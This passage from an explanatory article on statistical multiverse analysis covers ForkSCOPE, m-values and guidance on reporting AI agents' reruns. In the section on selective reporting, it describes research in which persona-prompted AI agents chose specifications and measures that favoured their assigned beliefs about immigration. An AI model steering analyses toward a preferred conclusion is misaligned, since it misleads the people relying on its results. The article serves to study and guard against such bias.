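ForkSCOPE, the method behind the 17 contested forks in the football analyses, instead starts from choices that analysts have already made. Balaji and colleagues found 3,946 decisions in the code, which reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. A model puts two options at the same fork only if one competent analyst could not do both in a single script. For example, dropping players with no skin-tone rating is an alternative to filling in their ratings, but adjusting for players' position on the field belongs to a separate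 fork because an analyst can do that as well as drop the unrated players.

This finds choices that a prepared list would miss. Of the most common decisions in the football analyses, 60% had no counterpart in the list that the analyses' creators had used. Most of the 317 forks were rare, however, and their exact number means little, since repeating the grouping on identical input gave between 281 and 317. But all 18 forks that at least a quarter of the analyses reached reappeared when Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the map from scratch. The work cost $804 for 223 analyses, excluding the cost of producing them.

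A third method asks how unusual a reported result is among the results that other analyses would have given. Miao and colleagues logged every specification that their agents tried on the immigration data, under personas for, against and neutral on immigration. Of more than 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed an AI review. The "m-value" of a reported result is then

$$m = 2 \times \min(\text{share of results at or below it},\ \text{share at or above it})$$

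An m-value measures how surprising a result is among other analyses of the same sample, whereas a p-value measures how surprising it would be in new samples if there were no effect. One human team had reported a very strong negative effect, with a z-statistic of −12.2. Its m-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 1.5% of the logged specifications gave a result at least as negative.

In this dataset, the choice of analysis affected the estimates more than sampling error did. The middle 95% of the agents' effect estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as a typical confidence interval. Of the human teams' results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection. The share was 40% among significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results.

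Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting by the human teams. That may be part of the explanation, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and those methods could also give unusual results. An extreme m-value doesn't make an analysis wrong. The correct standard errors in Paper C would look unusual in a collection where most analysts had made the same mistake.

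| Method | Starting point | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic multiverse analysis | One paper with its data and code | Which choices overturn its conclusion |
| ForkSCOPE | Many finished analyses | Which choices analysts made, and where they split |
| m-value | A log of every specification tried | How unusual one result is |

For a single project, a smaller version of the first method is often enough. The analyst makes a few independent runs, notes where they differ, adds any obvious alternatives and writes one script that runs every combination. Two forks with two options each and one with three options give only 12 specifications.

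### How selective reporting happens

Cheap reruns make it easy to find support for almost any claim that some runs favour. If 20% of runs support a claim, the probability that at least one of ten reruns supports it is

$$1-0.8^{10} = 0.89$$

With 20 reruns, the chance of getting at least one supporting run is 99%. Someone who reports only that run can include working code and a sensible explanation, and the reader cannot see the other runs.

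This can happen without bad intentions. An analyst who expects sales to rise may accept the first run that shows a rise, but look for a bug and try again after a run that shows a fall. The run that shows a fall may well contain a bug, but if the analyst checks only unwelcome results, mistakes in the welcome ones will go uncorrected.

An agent can do the same within a single run. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, two agents with opposing beliefs saw almost the same negative estimates from a simple regression. The agent opposed to immigration took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimates and decided to adjust for those differences.

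The agents also tended to choose measures that favoured their beliefs. Specifications based on the number of immigrants already in a country usually gave negative results, while those based on new arrivals more often gave positive ones. Agents in favour of immigration used new arrivals more often than agents opposed to it. A statistical model could predict the direction of a result quite accurately from a description of the choices alone, so someone who knows the data can steer the conclusion without altering the data.

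The number of runs can understate the number of analyses tried. If five agents each try 100 specifications and report one, their five reports are selected from 500 analyses. The analyst should set the number of runs and the criteria for excluding a run before seeing any results, and apply the same checks to every run.

### What the report should state

The following example describes an invented study of whether a loyalty scheme led more customers to buy again.

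| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Runs made | 20, a number fixed in advance; the agents could not see one another's work |
| Runs excluded | 2; one left out the December file and reported a rise of 6 points, the other invented missing dates and reported a rise of 9 |
| Work within each run | Agents fitted between one and seven models and chose one to report; the attached logs contain them all |
| Prompts | Full text attached, with no changes after the first run |
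| Models | Ten runs on each of two models, with exact versions, settings and dates |
| Distribution of results | 11 runs found a rise of 2.1 to 2.8 points; 7 found a change between −0.3 and 0.2 |
| Fork that changes the conclusion | The 11 runs included customers who joined after the scheme began; the 7 did not |
| Uncertainty from the sample | About ±0.9 points in a typical run |
| Conclusion | The repeat-purchase rate rose by about 2.5 points with new customers included, and showed no clear change among existing ones |

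As with trading volume, an average over all the runs (here a rise of about 1.5 points) would describe neither group. The company can also see from the separate results that the scheme may have attracted loyal customers rather than changed the habits of existing ones.

The results of excluded runs belong in the report because they let readers judge whether the exclusions affected the conclusion. Gao and Xiao set a good example by disclosing that they started 153 agents and analysed 150, excluding two that reached their spending limit and one that produced nothing.

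A model's general name doesn't identify its version, so Balaji and colleagues now record the version that answered each request. Reports should also include the code, because the text can leave out analysts' decisions. Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the decisions behind the AI reports and 53% of those behind the human reports from the text alone.

Gao and Xiao also suggest that authors list the important alternatives they considered but did not use, with a brief reason for each. In the loyalty study, the authors might explain that they did not analyse spending per customer because a price rise in the same month would have distorted it.

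Questions with a single right answer need a much shorter statement, such as "Four of five runs gave $5,000; the fifth gave $5,500 because it double-counted orders paid in instalments." An analyst who made only one run should report that too.
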